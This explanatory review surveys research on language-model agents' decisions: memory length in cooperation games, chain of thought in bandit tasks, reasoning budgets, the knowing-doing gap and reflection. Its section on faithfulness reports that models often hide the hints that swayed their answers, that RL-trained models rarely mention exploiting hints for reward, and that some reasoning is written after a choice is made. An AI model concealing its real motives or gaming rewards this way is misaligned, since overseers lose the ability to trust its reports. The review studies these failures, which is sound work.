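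In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the agents saw, from 0 to 80. They tested seven open-weight models in four cooperation games of up to 500 rounds. With no history, the agents mostly refused to cooperate, since they could not tell whether the others had cooperated. Two rounds of history raised cooperation sharply in most models. Longer histories reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw 2 past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

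When an agent sees the last 80 rounds, a defection stays in its prompt for 80 rounds, and so does every retaliation that follows. To test whether prompt length alone reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the length the same but replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so length alone had not caused the drop. Training Mistral-7B on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds raised its cooperation under the 80-round window by 15 to 79 points, depending on the game. A long history is therefore less risky for a model that treats past rounds as evidence about the future than for one that copies their pattern.

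## Does reasoning step by step improve the decisions?

An agent can work from text that it writes itself, its *chain of thought*, as well as from the past results in its prompt. Reasoning this way often improves decisions, but in some tasks it has no effect or makes them worse. In one direct comparison, reasoning cut five models' losses by 31 to 59% in a long game with changing rewards, but in a short game with fixed rewards, three of the five lost more when they reasoned.

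### How writing can change an action

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers (80 in Llama 3.1 70B). If the model must answer immediately, any counting or comparing has to fit into those 80 steps. If it first writes 100 tokens, each becomes input for the next pass, so the longest possible chain of steps grows about a hundredfold.

A model that reasons step by step also writes down intermediate results, which it then reads. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini wrote that machine 1 had paid −8 and −6, an average of −7, and that machine 2 had paid −8, 0 and −9, an average of −5.67. Gemini added that so few results proved little, and chose machine 1 because it had tried that machine less often.

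Reasoning may also bring up a known strategy. A model that writes "this is a multi-armed bandit problem" is likely to continue with the standard textbook advice for such problems.

Any of these effects can make a different action more likely. Suppose a model always presses blue when it answers at once. If it reasons first and concludes 30% of the time that green is worth another try, it will press green about 30% of the time. This assumes that the model acts on its conclusions, but models sometimes reason correctly and then choose a different action.

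The simplest way to get a chain of thought is to ask for one, with a phrase like "think step by step". In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a format in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives the result, and repeats. A shopping agent might write that the page doesn't list the product's weight, open the product details, and then reason about what it finds there. This loop is now the normal way to run an agent.

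Reasoning models reason without being asked to. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning to make texts that end in correct answers more likely. Users can often set a *reasoning budget*, either as a level of effort or as a maximum number of tokens. Varying the budget of one model gives experimenters the cleanest comparison, because the prompt and the weights stay the same. Asking a model to reason changes the prompt, and replacing an ordinary model with a reasoning model changes the weights.

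### Thinking on and off in two bandit tasks

Zhang and colleagues used two tasks for which psychologists had already collected human data. In the short task, 45 people recruited online played 20 games of ten rounds, each game with two new slot machines whose average rewards stayed fixed. In the changing task, 31 men, mostly students, played one game of 300 rounds in a laboratory with four machines. The machines' average rewards started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random while being pulled towards 50. On average, any machine's lead halves in about 42 rounds, so an agent has to keep checking the others.

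Three non-reasoning models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) played with and without a prompt inviting them to "think out loud". Among the reasoning models, o3-mini played at low and high reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played with thinking off and on. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, so it played in only one configuration. Each configuration played the short game 300 times and the changing game 15 times.

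The researchers wanted to know how the agents explored as well as how much they earned. In *random exploration*, an agent sometimes passes over the apparent best option without regard to what it would learn. In *directed exploration*, it favours options it knows little about. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a careful learner would believe after each round. For every option $k$ this is an estimate $Q_k$ and an uncertainty $S_k$, the standard deviation of that estimate. After a reward $r$, the estimate for the chosen option becomes

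$$Q_k + \kappa\,(r - Q_k), \qquad \kappa = \frac{S_k^2}{S_k^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rewards. In the short task $S_k^2$ starts at 100 and $\sigma^2$ is 10, so the first reward moves the estimate 91% of the way to $r$, and the second moves it 48% of the way. In the changing task, uncertainty about an option grows again while the agent leaves it alone.

They then fitted a rule for the choices:

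$$P(a_t = k) \;\propto\; \exp\big\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1}=k)\,]\big\}.$$

A low $\beta$ means a lot of random exploration, a positive $\varphi$ means directed exploration, and $\rho$ is a tendency to repeat the last choice. Suppose one machine has an estimate of 10 with an uncertainty of 2, and the other has an estimate of 8 with an uncertainty of 4. With people's $\beta$ of 0.44 and no other influence, the second machine gets 29% of the choices. Adding people's $\varphi$ of 1.08 raises that to 52%.

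In the table, arrows run from less reasoning to more.

| Agent | Regret, short task | Regret, changing task | $\varphi$, short task | $\varphi$, changing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 → 12.7 | 3,599 → 2,473 | −0.26 → 0.11 | −7.98 → −10.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 → 15.7 | 3,686 → 1,504 | −0.11 → 1.67 | −6.06 → −2.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 → 16.6 | 3,089 → 1,678 | −0.22 → 2.55 | −4.42 → −3.46 |
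| o3-mini | 11.9 → 14.1 | 3,064 → 1,804 | 1.20 → 2.56 | −6.56 → −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7 → 15.7 | 2,551 → 1,551 | 0.36 → 1.10 | −4.19 → −2.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0 | 1,532 | 3.61 | −2.46 |
| People | 11.3 | 1,509 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| UCB | 14.7 | 2,308 | 1.40 | −9.98 |

In the short task, reasoning made all five models explore less randomly and in a more directed way, but three of them explored more than the task needed. The gap between the two machines averages about 11.3 points, while luck typically moves a single reward by about 3, so one try of each machine usually shows which is better. Trying each once loses an average of 11.3 points compared with choosing the better machine both times, and people lost the same amount. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 lost 5.6 points more than without it, which is half the average loss from pressing the worse machine once. When Zhang and colleagues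 extended the short task to 300 rounds, the reasoning models' regret came close to UCB's.

In the changing task, reasoning lowered regret (calculated here from actual payouts) in all five pairs, each time by more than twice the standard error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did best, but the data don't establish this for most of the reasoning agents. With only 15 runs each, GPT-4o mini was the only agent in its higher-reasoning setting that was statistically distinguishable from the human average.

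People and models used different strategies, though. In the changing task, $\varphi$ is positive for people and negative for every model, which means the models avoided machines they had not tried for a while. Zhang and colleagues describe this avoidance as a failure of directed exploration. Reasoning brought $\varphi$ closer to zero in four of the five pairs.

UCB's result suggests, more narrowly, that the models may be treating rewards as fixed. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, yet its $\varphi$ in the changing task is −9.98. It treats rewards as fixed, so the bonus depends on how often it has tried a machine and not on how long ago. The prompt described the machines only as providing "uncertain rewards over time", and the models, like UCB, committed most strongly at around round 50 before adjusting. If treating rewards as fixed is the cause, telling the model that averages drift might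 help more than a larger budget, but the experiment did not test this.

A second fitted model measures how quickly agents stop exploring. In it, an agent adds random noise to each option's average, and the noise shrinks with the number of tries $k$ as $1/(k+1)^{\alpha}$. In theory the best $\alpha$ is 0.5, which cuts the noise to a fifth after 24 tries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised $\alpha$ from 0.29 to 0.39, so the noise remaining after 24 tries fell from 40% to 28% of its initial level. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an $\alpha$ near 0 and hardly reduced their exploration, while o3-mini had an $\alpha$ above 0.5 and stopped exploring too early.

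The paper also concludes that reasoning makes models explore more like people. This is true of several models in the short task, but the prompt began by telling the model that it was "a real human agent", so some of the resemblance may come from role-playing.

### Little Alchemy 2

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a video game with far more options than the handful in a bandit task. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Each model made 500 attempts, and the paper compared the results with data from 29,493 human players.

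| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

Of the five models, only the two reasoning models beat the people. The human result is probably too low for a fair comparison, since the players made only about 159 attempts on average and 90% of them stopped before 500. The three ordinary models therefore look better than they were, and DeepSeek-R1's lead is in some doubt.

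Pan and colleagues looked at two motives for picking an element: uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used, and *empowerment*, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Most models' choices depended on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the ordinary models try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing.

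To explain why most models settled on a choice too early, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's activity into separate features, to find the features that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choice. The best feature for the choice was in layer 1 and the best for uncertainty was in layer 2, but the best for empowerment was in layer 72. The researchers infer that the model decides before it has computed which elements open up new possibilities.

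If this is right, it suggests one way reasoning helps. A result from layer 72 cannot reach layer 1 in the same pass, but once the model writes it down, layer 1 can use it in the next pass.

The evidence does not fully support this explanation. A feature in layer 1 can predict the choice without determining it, because later layers can still change it. When the researchers switched off the empowerment feature, the model made fewer choices guided by empowerment, so layer 1 cannot have entirely settled the decision. The researchers also did not examine the internal workings of o1 or DeepSeek-R1.

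When prompted to reason, GPT-4o wrote much shorter texts than DeepSeek-R1, with less analysis of past attempts and likely outcomes. Other changes to the prompts brought no significant improvement. Training therefore seems to matter more than prompting a model to reason, although the two models come from different companies and also differ in many other ways.

### Budgets and overthinking

Current models show that a larger budget can be worth a great deal or nothing. *Claw-Eval*, a test of agents that use tools, ran two of them on 161 general tasks. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports the share of tasks that each model completed in all three attempts:

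| Model | Budget | Completed | Tokens written per attempt | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | low | 57.8% | 2,381 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 61.5% | 3,631 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 60.2% | 5,518 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 32.3% | 1,659 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 34.2% | 2,014 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 55.9% | 4,342 | 11.6 |

GPT-5.4 wrote more than twice as much at the high budget as at the low one, with no clear gain, since differences of 2 to 4 points are within the noise for 161 tasks. Gemini gained 23.6 points, nearly all of them between medium and high, so a designer who tried only the lower two settings would have concluded that its budget did not matter. Its tool calls also doubled, so some of the gain may come from collecting more information rather than from reasoning more about the same information.

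Reasoning also helped in games that models play from screenshots. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on two collections of games. Turning thinking on raised its average progress from 8.1% to 28.0% in BALROG, which includes mazes and dungeon games, and from 34.6% to 49.3% in GameWorld's browser games. The model wrote 1,636 tokens of reasoning per decision.

Training can replace some of this reasoning. Three models trained from Qwen3.8-27B to choose actions without writing anything scored between 22.0% and 33.3% on BALROG. On GameWorld, the best of them scored 40.9%, which was still lower than with reasoning.

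The games were also paused until the model finished. At 100 tokens per second, 1,636 tokens take about 16 seconds, which is far too slow for driving or a live conversation. Lin and colleagues ran GameWorld in real time with thinking turned off, and delays of up to 1.1 seconds per decision did not measurably hurt performance.

Long reasoning can use up resources that later steps need, as *PORA* (2026) points out. An agent with 20,000 tokens for a 40-move game has 500 per move, and at 1,636 per move it would run out after 12. If $\Delta V$ is the expected improvement in the final result from $n$ more tokens now, and $\lambda$ is what a token is worth to later steps, the extra reasoning pays when

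$$\Delta V > \lambda n.$$

$\lambda$ is close to zero when the budget is ample and rises when it is tight, so the same amount of reasoning at the same step can help in one run and hurt in another. *PORA* describes a controller that learns to make this comparison from the remaining budget and the number of decisions left.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking as a preference for reasoning about the environment over interacting with it, which is more specific than the word's frequent meaning of reasoning for too long. A coding agent that overthinks might write pages predicting a test's result instead of running the test. Across the models in the study, more overthinking was associated with fewer solved software issues. Selecting the solution with the lower overthinking score improved performance by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%.

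Selecting solutions by their overthinking score is useful, but it does not prove that overthinking causes failure. A hard issue could lead to both long reasoning and a wrong solution, and the selection rule would still work as long as the score correlates with failure.

Small models often cannot use a large token budget well. According to *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of multi-step questions, and answered only about 12% of those correctly.

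### Which tasks gain from reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning is most likely to help with decisions that need calculation. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty for reasoning beyond a set length. On computation-heavy decisions, its accuracy rose from 52.9% with a limit of 512 tokens to 59.2% with 2,048, but only to 59.9% with 3,072. Without the penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the model wrote about 60% more than with the 3,072-token limit. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which slower answers did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and faster answers did better on common sense.

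Reasoning helps little when a model cannot extract the facts it needs from its input. Lin and colleagues asked models whether objects in a video would touch and whether a car was about to crash. Chance was 50%, and none of the 13 models with a thinking mode exceeded 58% on either question, however much reasoning they were allowed. This evidence covers only a few kinds of question.

A poor result without reasoning is a weaker sign that reasoning will help. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgements of scientific ideas, compares direct answers with those of agents that can search and check. The agents often did better where direct answers were close to chance, but many did worse where direct answers were already fairly good. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because results near chance have more room to improve than to get worse. The agents also had tools, so their gains do not come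 from reasoning alone.

The effect of reasoning is less clear when a model has to infer a rule from examples. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that chain of thought sometimes hurts more than it helps on such tasks. This harm doesn't apply to every task of this kind, because reasoning helped in the changing bandit task, which also requires learning from examples. One risk is that the model sticks to an early guess, much as reasoning models choosing experiments stayed close to past candidates.

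A very short reasoning budget can be worse than none. When Lin and colleagues cut DiffusionGemma's reasoning off at 128 tokens, its accuracy fell by more than 13 points on both images and videos. Interrupted reasoning may leave the model with an incomplete argument, or with a first idea it would later have rejected. The effect is large, but it comes from a single model.

Reasoning usually made the models' probabilities worse. Lin and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, putting 60% on the right answer scores 0.32, and putting 90% on the wrong answer scores 1.62. Reasoning worsened the scores of 10 of the 13 models on images and 12 of the 13 on videos, even though it could raise accuracy. This matters for an agent that asks a person for help whenever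 it is less than 80% sure, because reasoning could make it right more often but also more confident when it is wrong.

Better decisions can also be expensive. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested on single text decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, at 81.1%, even at its lowest reasoning effort. It cost about 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, a fast model that reached 71.2% with reasoning off. Switching from Luna to Opus would avoid about 10 errors per 100 decisions, so each avoided error would cost about as much as 700 Luna decisions. Because the comparison is between two different models, it does not show how much of the extra accuracy comes from reasoning.

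## Do agents act on what they have reasoned?

Reasoning can improve an agent's decisions only if the agent acts on it. Sometimes a model works out what to do and then does something else, which researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-known measurement of this gap, made on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but experiments on newer models help explain what went wrong.

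### Greediness and frequency bias

The Gemma models pressed coloured buttons for 50 rounds. The researchers drew each button's average payout from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the main condition single payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. They measured exploration by *action coverage*, the share of the $K$ buttons that the agent has pressed at least once by round $t$:

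$$C_t = \frac{|\{a : n_t(a) > 0\}|}{K}.$$

With ten buttons and a chain of thought, coverage reached 40% for the smallest model and 65% for the other two, compared with about 25% for all three without a chain of thought. Coverage levelled off after about ten rounds, even when the smallest and largest models played for 100. If an agent stopped exploring at a moment unrelated to its payouts, 65% coverage would mean that it never pressed the best button in 35% of games. The true share is probably lower, because agents tend to stop once they find a button that pays well.

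Schmied and colleagues call this pattern *greediness*, a strong preference for the best of the few options tried so far. With 20 buttons, even the largest Gemma models tried only 45% of them, and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families levelled off in the same way. The labels also affected how many options the models tried. When ten options were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of them.

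*Frequency bias* is a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history, even if another has paid better. To isolate it, the researchers took short histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave each button before any reasoning. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button over a better-paying one in 96% of cases. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14% and mostly chose the button that had paid best, though it still explored too little.

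### What the model calculated and what it pressed

To measure the knowing-doing gap, the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score, and press a button accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 rounds each, making 3,200 decisions in total. The researchers recalculated the scores and counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest also had the highest recalculated score, even if the model's figures were a little off.

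They sorted the presses into three groups. An *optimal* press went to the button with the highest score. A *greedy* press went to the button with the highest score among those already tried, when an untried button scored higher. All remaining presses were *other*. These are the results as percentages of all decisions:

| | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
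| Reasoning incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The published figures don't quite match. The main text gives the share of correct reasoning as 87% and the appendix as 89%, while the top row adds up to 90.3%. The 58% for greedy presses is a share of all decisions, though the caption describes it as a share of correctly reasoned ones. The share among correctly reasoned decisions is 64% (58.1 divided by 90.3), the figure given in the paper's introduction. By the same method, the model pressed the optimal button after only 24% of its correct calculations.

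The definitions make this gap narrower than it sounds. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so once an agent has tried every button, a greedy press also counts as optimal. Every press in the greedy column therefore came before the agent had tried every button. In those rounds, the model could pass the reasoning test just by recognising that untried buttons come first. An agent stuck on one button also repeats the same mismatch round after round, so the 3,200 decisions contain far fewer independent mistakes.

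One printed response shows such a mismatch. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green (the correct values are about 1.58 and 1.62) and infinity for the other buttons, which it planned to "explore later". It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The press was consistent with that conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted the scores the model had just calculated.

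The model did much better when the harness made it try every button first. According to the first version of the study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter model then almost matched UCB. It could use information about all the buttons but did not collect it on its own.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues tried to correct these habits by rewarding reasoning that led to good payouts:

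1. The model plays 16 games, drawn from a pool of 512, for 50 rounds each. In every round it writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action.
2. The harness carries out the action and records the payout. If the text contains no valid action, the harness subtracts 5 points and presses a random button.
3. For each round, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that round to the end of the game and subtracts a typical total. The result is the *advantage* $A$, which is positive if things went better than usual.
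4. As in the bandit training described earlier, texts with a positive $A$ become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats for 30,000 updates.

To keep each update small, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the text's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits $\rho$ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If $A = 2$, raising $\rho$ to 1.2 gives a value of 2.4, and raising it to 1.5 gives no more. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

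These are the results for the 2-billion model. In tic-tac-toe, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with ten buttons | 40% | 52% |
| Choosing a frequent but worse button, 0–10 repeats | 70% | 35% |
| The same, 0–100 repeats | 96% | 67% |
| Average tic-tac-toe result against random moves | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average tic-tac-toe result against an optimal opponent | −0.95 | 0.00 |

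Adding a bonus point during training for each newly tried button raised coverage to about 70%. Without a chain of thought, the trained model did only about as well as an untrained model that reasons. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model are less clear. According to the main text, training lowered its regret, but according to the appendix, the untrained version did better in one comparison, perhaps because 50 rounds were too few for the trained model to benefit from its extra exploration.

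The researchers also conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure this. They measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, without this training, and their results after training cover only the two smaller models.

*PaperGuide* (2026) provides a little direct evidence. It used a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it as an agent that reads scientific papers. When the model's reasoning was correct, it took the correct action 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% after. But the main problem was that its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of decisions before training and 16.5% after. Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so many responses probably contained no usable calculation.

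### Ignored reasoning or poor execution?

A model's actions may not match its reasoning for two reasons. A habit such as greediness may determine the action regardless of the reasoning, or the model may act on its reasoning but lack the skill to draw the right conclusion from a correct calculation. The stated conclusion helps to distinguish these cases. If the action contradicts it, the model did not act on its reasoning. The error lies between the calculation and the conclusion if those two disagree and the action matches the conclusion. Experimenters can also replace the reasoning with a different text and see whether the action changes.

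Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these steps with agents playing poker. The agents' actions contradicted their explicitly labelled decisions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program that searched the free text for phrases like "should raise", the apparent rate of contradiction was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked up an action that the model had considered and rejected. Careless extraction of a model's conclusion can therefore produce a large but false gap between knowing and doing.

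More errors occurred before the agents reached a conclusion. In a second test, each agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the *pot odds* (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the difference exceeded 5 percentage points, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its rule in this way in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%.

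In 217 of its 218 misapplications of the rule, Haiku acted more cautiously than the rule required. Wang argues that poor arithmetic would have caused errors in both directions. This is only partly convincing, because when the rule requires a raise, every error is a cautious one. Better evidence against poor arithmetic is that telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Haiku could therefore often follow the rule but let another consideration override it. The rule is also crude, and a good player might sometimes call when it requires a raise. Gemma was harder to correct. Its behaviour hardly changed when Schmied and colleagues told it that infinite scores are strictly better than all others.

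Experiments that replace a model's reasoning show that the reasoning can determine its action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. They then combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that had followed the inserted reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in response to the prompt.

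*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a similar swap in a task with locked and unlocked files. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 4 pairs of tasks and an unlocked one in 37. With reasoning written for the other version of the task, it moved a locked file in 39 and an unlocked one in 4. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, where the count for locked files rose from 7 to 12 and the count for unlocked files fell from 12 to 7.

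Reasoning also helps agents to use what they know. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models sometimes correctly judged that a task needed a tool but failed to call it, and sometimes did the opposite. The difference between the two rates was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for its reasoning version. The two versions were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

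The clearest evidence for a lack of skill comes from models that pick an action from a list in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) asked 17 such systems, and GPT-6.1 for comparison, what to do in situations from household simulators, customer service and other tasks. It also asked them separate factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

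To find out why, the researchers built situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the right action. Two of the fast systems, JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but could not reliably do both in a single pass. They answered the factual questions almost perfectly, and they almost always chose the right action when they saw only a list of the facts. When they had to find the facts in the agent's history and also apply the rules, they were right only about 80% of the time. Adding their own earlier answers to the prompt raised this to 97% for JEV and 96% for Qwen.

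GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, was right 93% of the time. It had all four facts correct in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its mistakes were misreadings. In the household simulators and text games, between 34% and 96% of its actions that were marked wrong after a correct reading, depending on the simulator, were as good as the ones in the answer key.

For agents that reason in writing, poor execution is the better explanation of most mismatches between reasoning and action, though a preference such as caution can also override a rule the agent is able to apply. Poor execution would also fit the experiment-choosing models described earlier, which wrote about exploring but stayed close to past candidates. Three of the grid-world failures that Okcu and colleagues examined are exceptions, because the model moved into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately,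 that the way was blocked. The question is still open for Gemma because nobody has reported how often its presses contradicted its last written conclusion, though this could be checked from the existing responses.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the cause?

A model can act on its reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out what caused the action. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer C, for example, the model may write an argument for C that never mentions the professor, and then answer C. The argument led to the answer, and might do so again in another prompt, but the professor's opinion led the model to write the argument. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it includes the factors that determined the choice.

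Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate depended on the hint:

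| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly.

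The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer. It acknowledged only 39% in the 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues that Young built on, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25%. Young used more explicit hints and a looser criterion for acknowledgment. Judging the same 10,276 responses a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted one by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

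Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can read the reasoning. A simple keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Answering multiple-choice questions differs from making decisions as an agent, but one of Chen's results is closer to an agent's situation. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An agent trained to complete tasks may learn similar shortcuts and may not mention them in its reasoning.

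The grid-world agent shows that the text can also mislead readers about when a choice was made. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Text that reads like weighing up options may therefore be written after the choice has been made.

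The later text can still affect the action. When the researchers inserted a sentence in favour of the second-choice move, the model always switched to it if its eventual move had a probability below 70%. It switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 95% or more.

### What a reader can infer from an agent's log

The most reliable part of a log is an explicit final decision in a fixed format, which nearly always matches the action. A correct calculation earlier in the log is weaker evidence of what the agent did, because the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from it. To judge whether the decision was sound, a reader has to check each step of the reasoning.

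A log that doesn't mention a motive is only weak evidence that the motive played no part. Suppose a customer's stated opinion sways an agent in 20% of decisions, and the agent acknowledges this 54% of the time, the rate for the professor hint, and never acknowledges it otherwise. If a log doesn't mention the opinion, the probability that it swayed the agent is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.46}{0.2 \times 0.46 + 0.8} \approx 10\%.$$

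If an agent's log doesn't mention an opinion included in the prompt, the opinion is less likely to have influenced the choice, but it still may have. A mention isn't proof of influence either, since an agent can refer to an opinion and then reject it. A more informative test is to run the same decision several times with the opinion in the prompt and several times without it. If the choices differ by more than chance would explain, the opinion affected them, whether or not the log mentions it.

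## Does reflecting on past attempts help?

An agent can read back over a failed attempt, write down what to change, and see that advice when it tries again. People who build agents often call this *introspection*, but they also use that word for a model's ability to form accurate beliefs about its own behaviour. These are different skills, because a model could write sound advice about a lost game and still be unable to predict its own next move. *Reflection* is a clearer name for reviewing past attempts. Reflection has raised success rates in many experiments, mostly where something outside the model showed whether an attempt had worked.

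### From one attempt to the next

Reflection is a loop of five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness saves its actions and their results.
2. A test, a game or a second model judges the outcome.
3. The model reads the record and the outcome and writes a short review.
4. The harness stores the review, often alongside a few earlier ones.
5. The harness adds the stored reviews to the prompt, and the agent tries again.

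A review of a past attempt helps only if reading it makes the agent more likely to choose better actions. Suppose an agent fails to heat an egg in a household game and writes, "I went to the microwave without picking up the egg. Next time, check what I am holding first." This review identifies the mistake and a check that would prevent it.

Suppose an agent in a button game gets a payout on four of its first five presses of green and writes in its review, "Green is the best button. Press it from the start." Green's true success rate is 0.4, and another button's is 0.6. A button with a rate of 0.4 pays at least four times in five presses about 9% of the time. If the game has four such buttons and the agent presses each five times, the chance that at least one pays this often is about 30%. The review omits the number of presses, which would have shown how weak the evidence was. An agent that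 follows it learns nothing more about the other buttons. A better review would be, "Green paid 4 times out of 5, which may be luck. Try every button at least 20 times before settling."

### Reflexion and Introspective Tips

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested Reflexion, the best-known version of the loop, on 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with GPT-3 choosing the actions. The agent stopped to write a review when it met a simple condition, such as having taken more than 30 actions. Its prompt included the last three reviews. Over 12 trials the agent completed 130 of the tasks, and its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that restarted without reviews. The paper also reported gains of 20 points on questions about Wikipedia articles and up to 11 points on Python programming.

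A household task counts as solved once any trial succeeds. On the Wikipedia questions, the harness checked each answer against the correct one and let the agent retry only after a failure, so a review could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Some of the benefit therefore comes from stopping once an answer is correct. The reviews themselves also helped, raising accuracy on these questions by 8 points more than showing the agent its latest attempt did.

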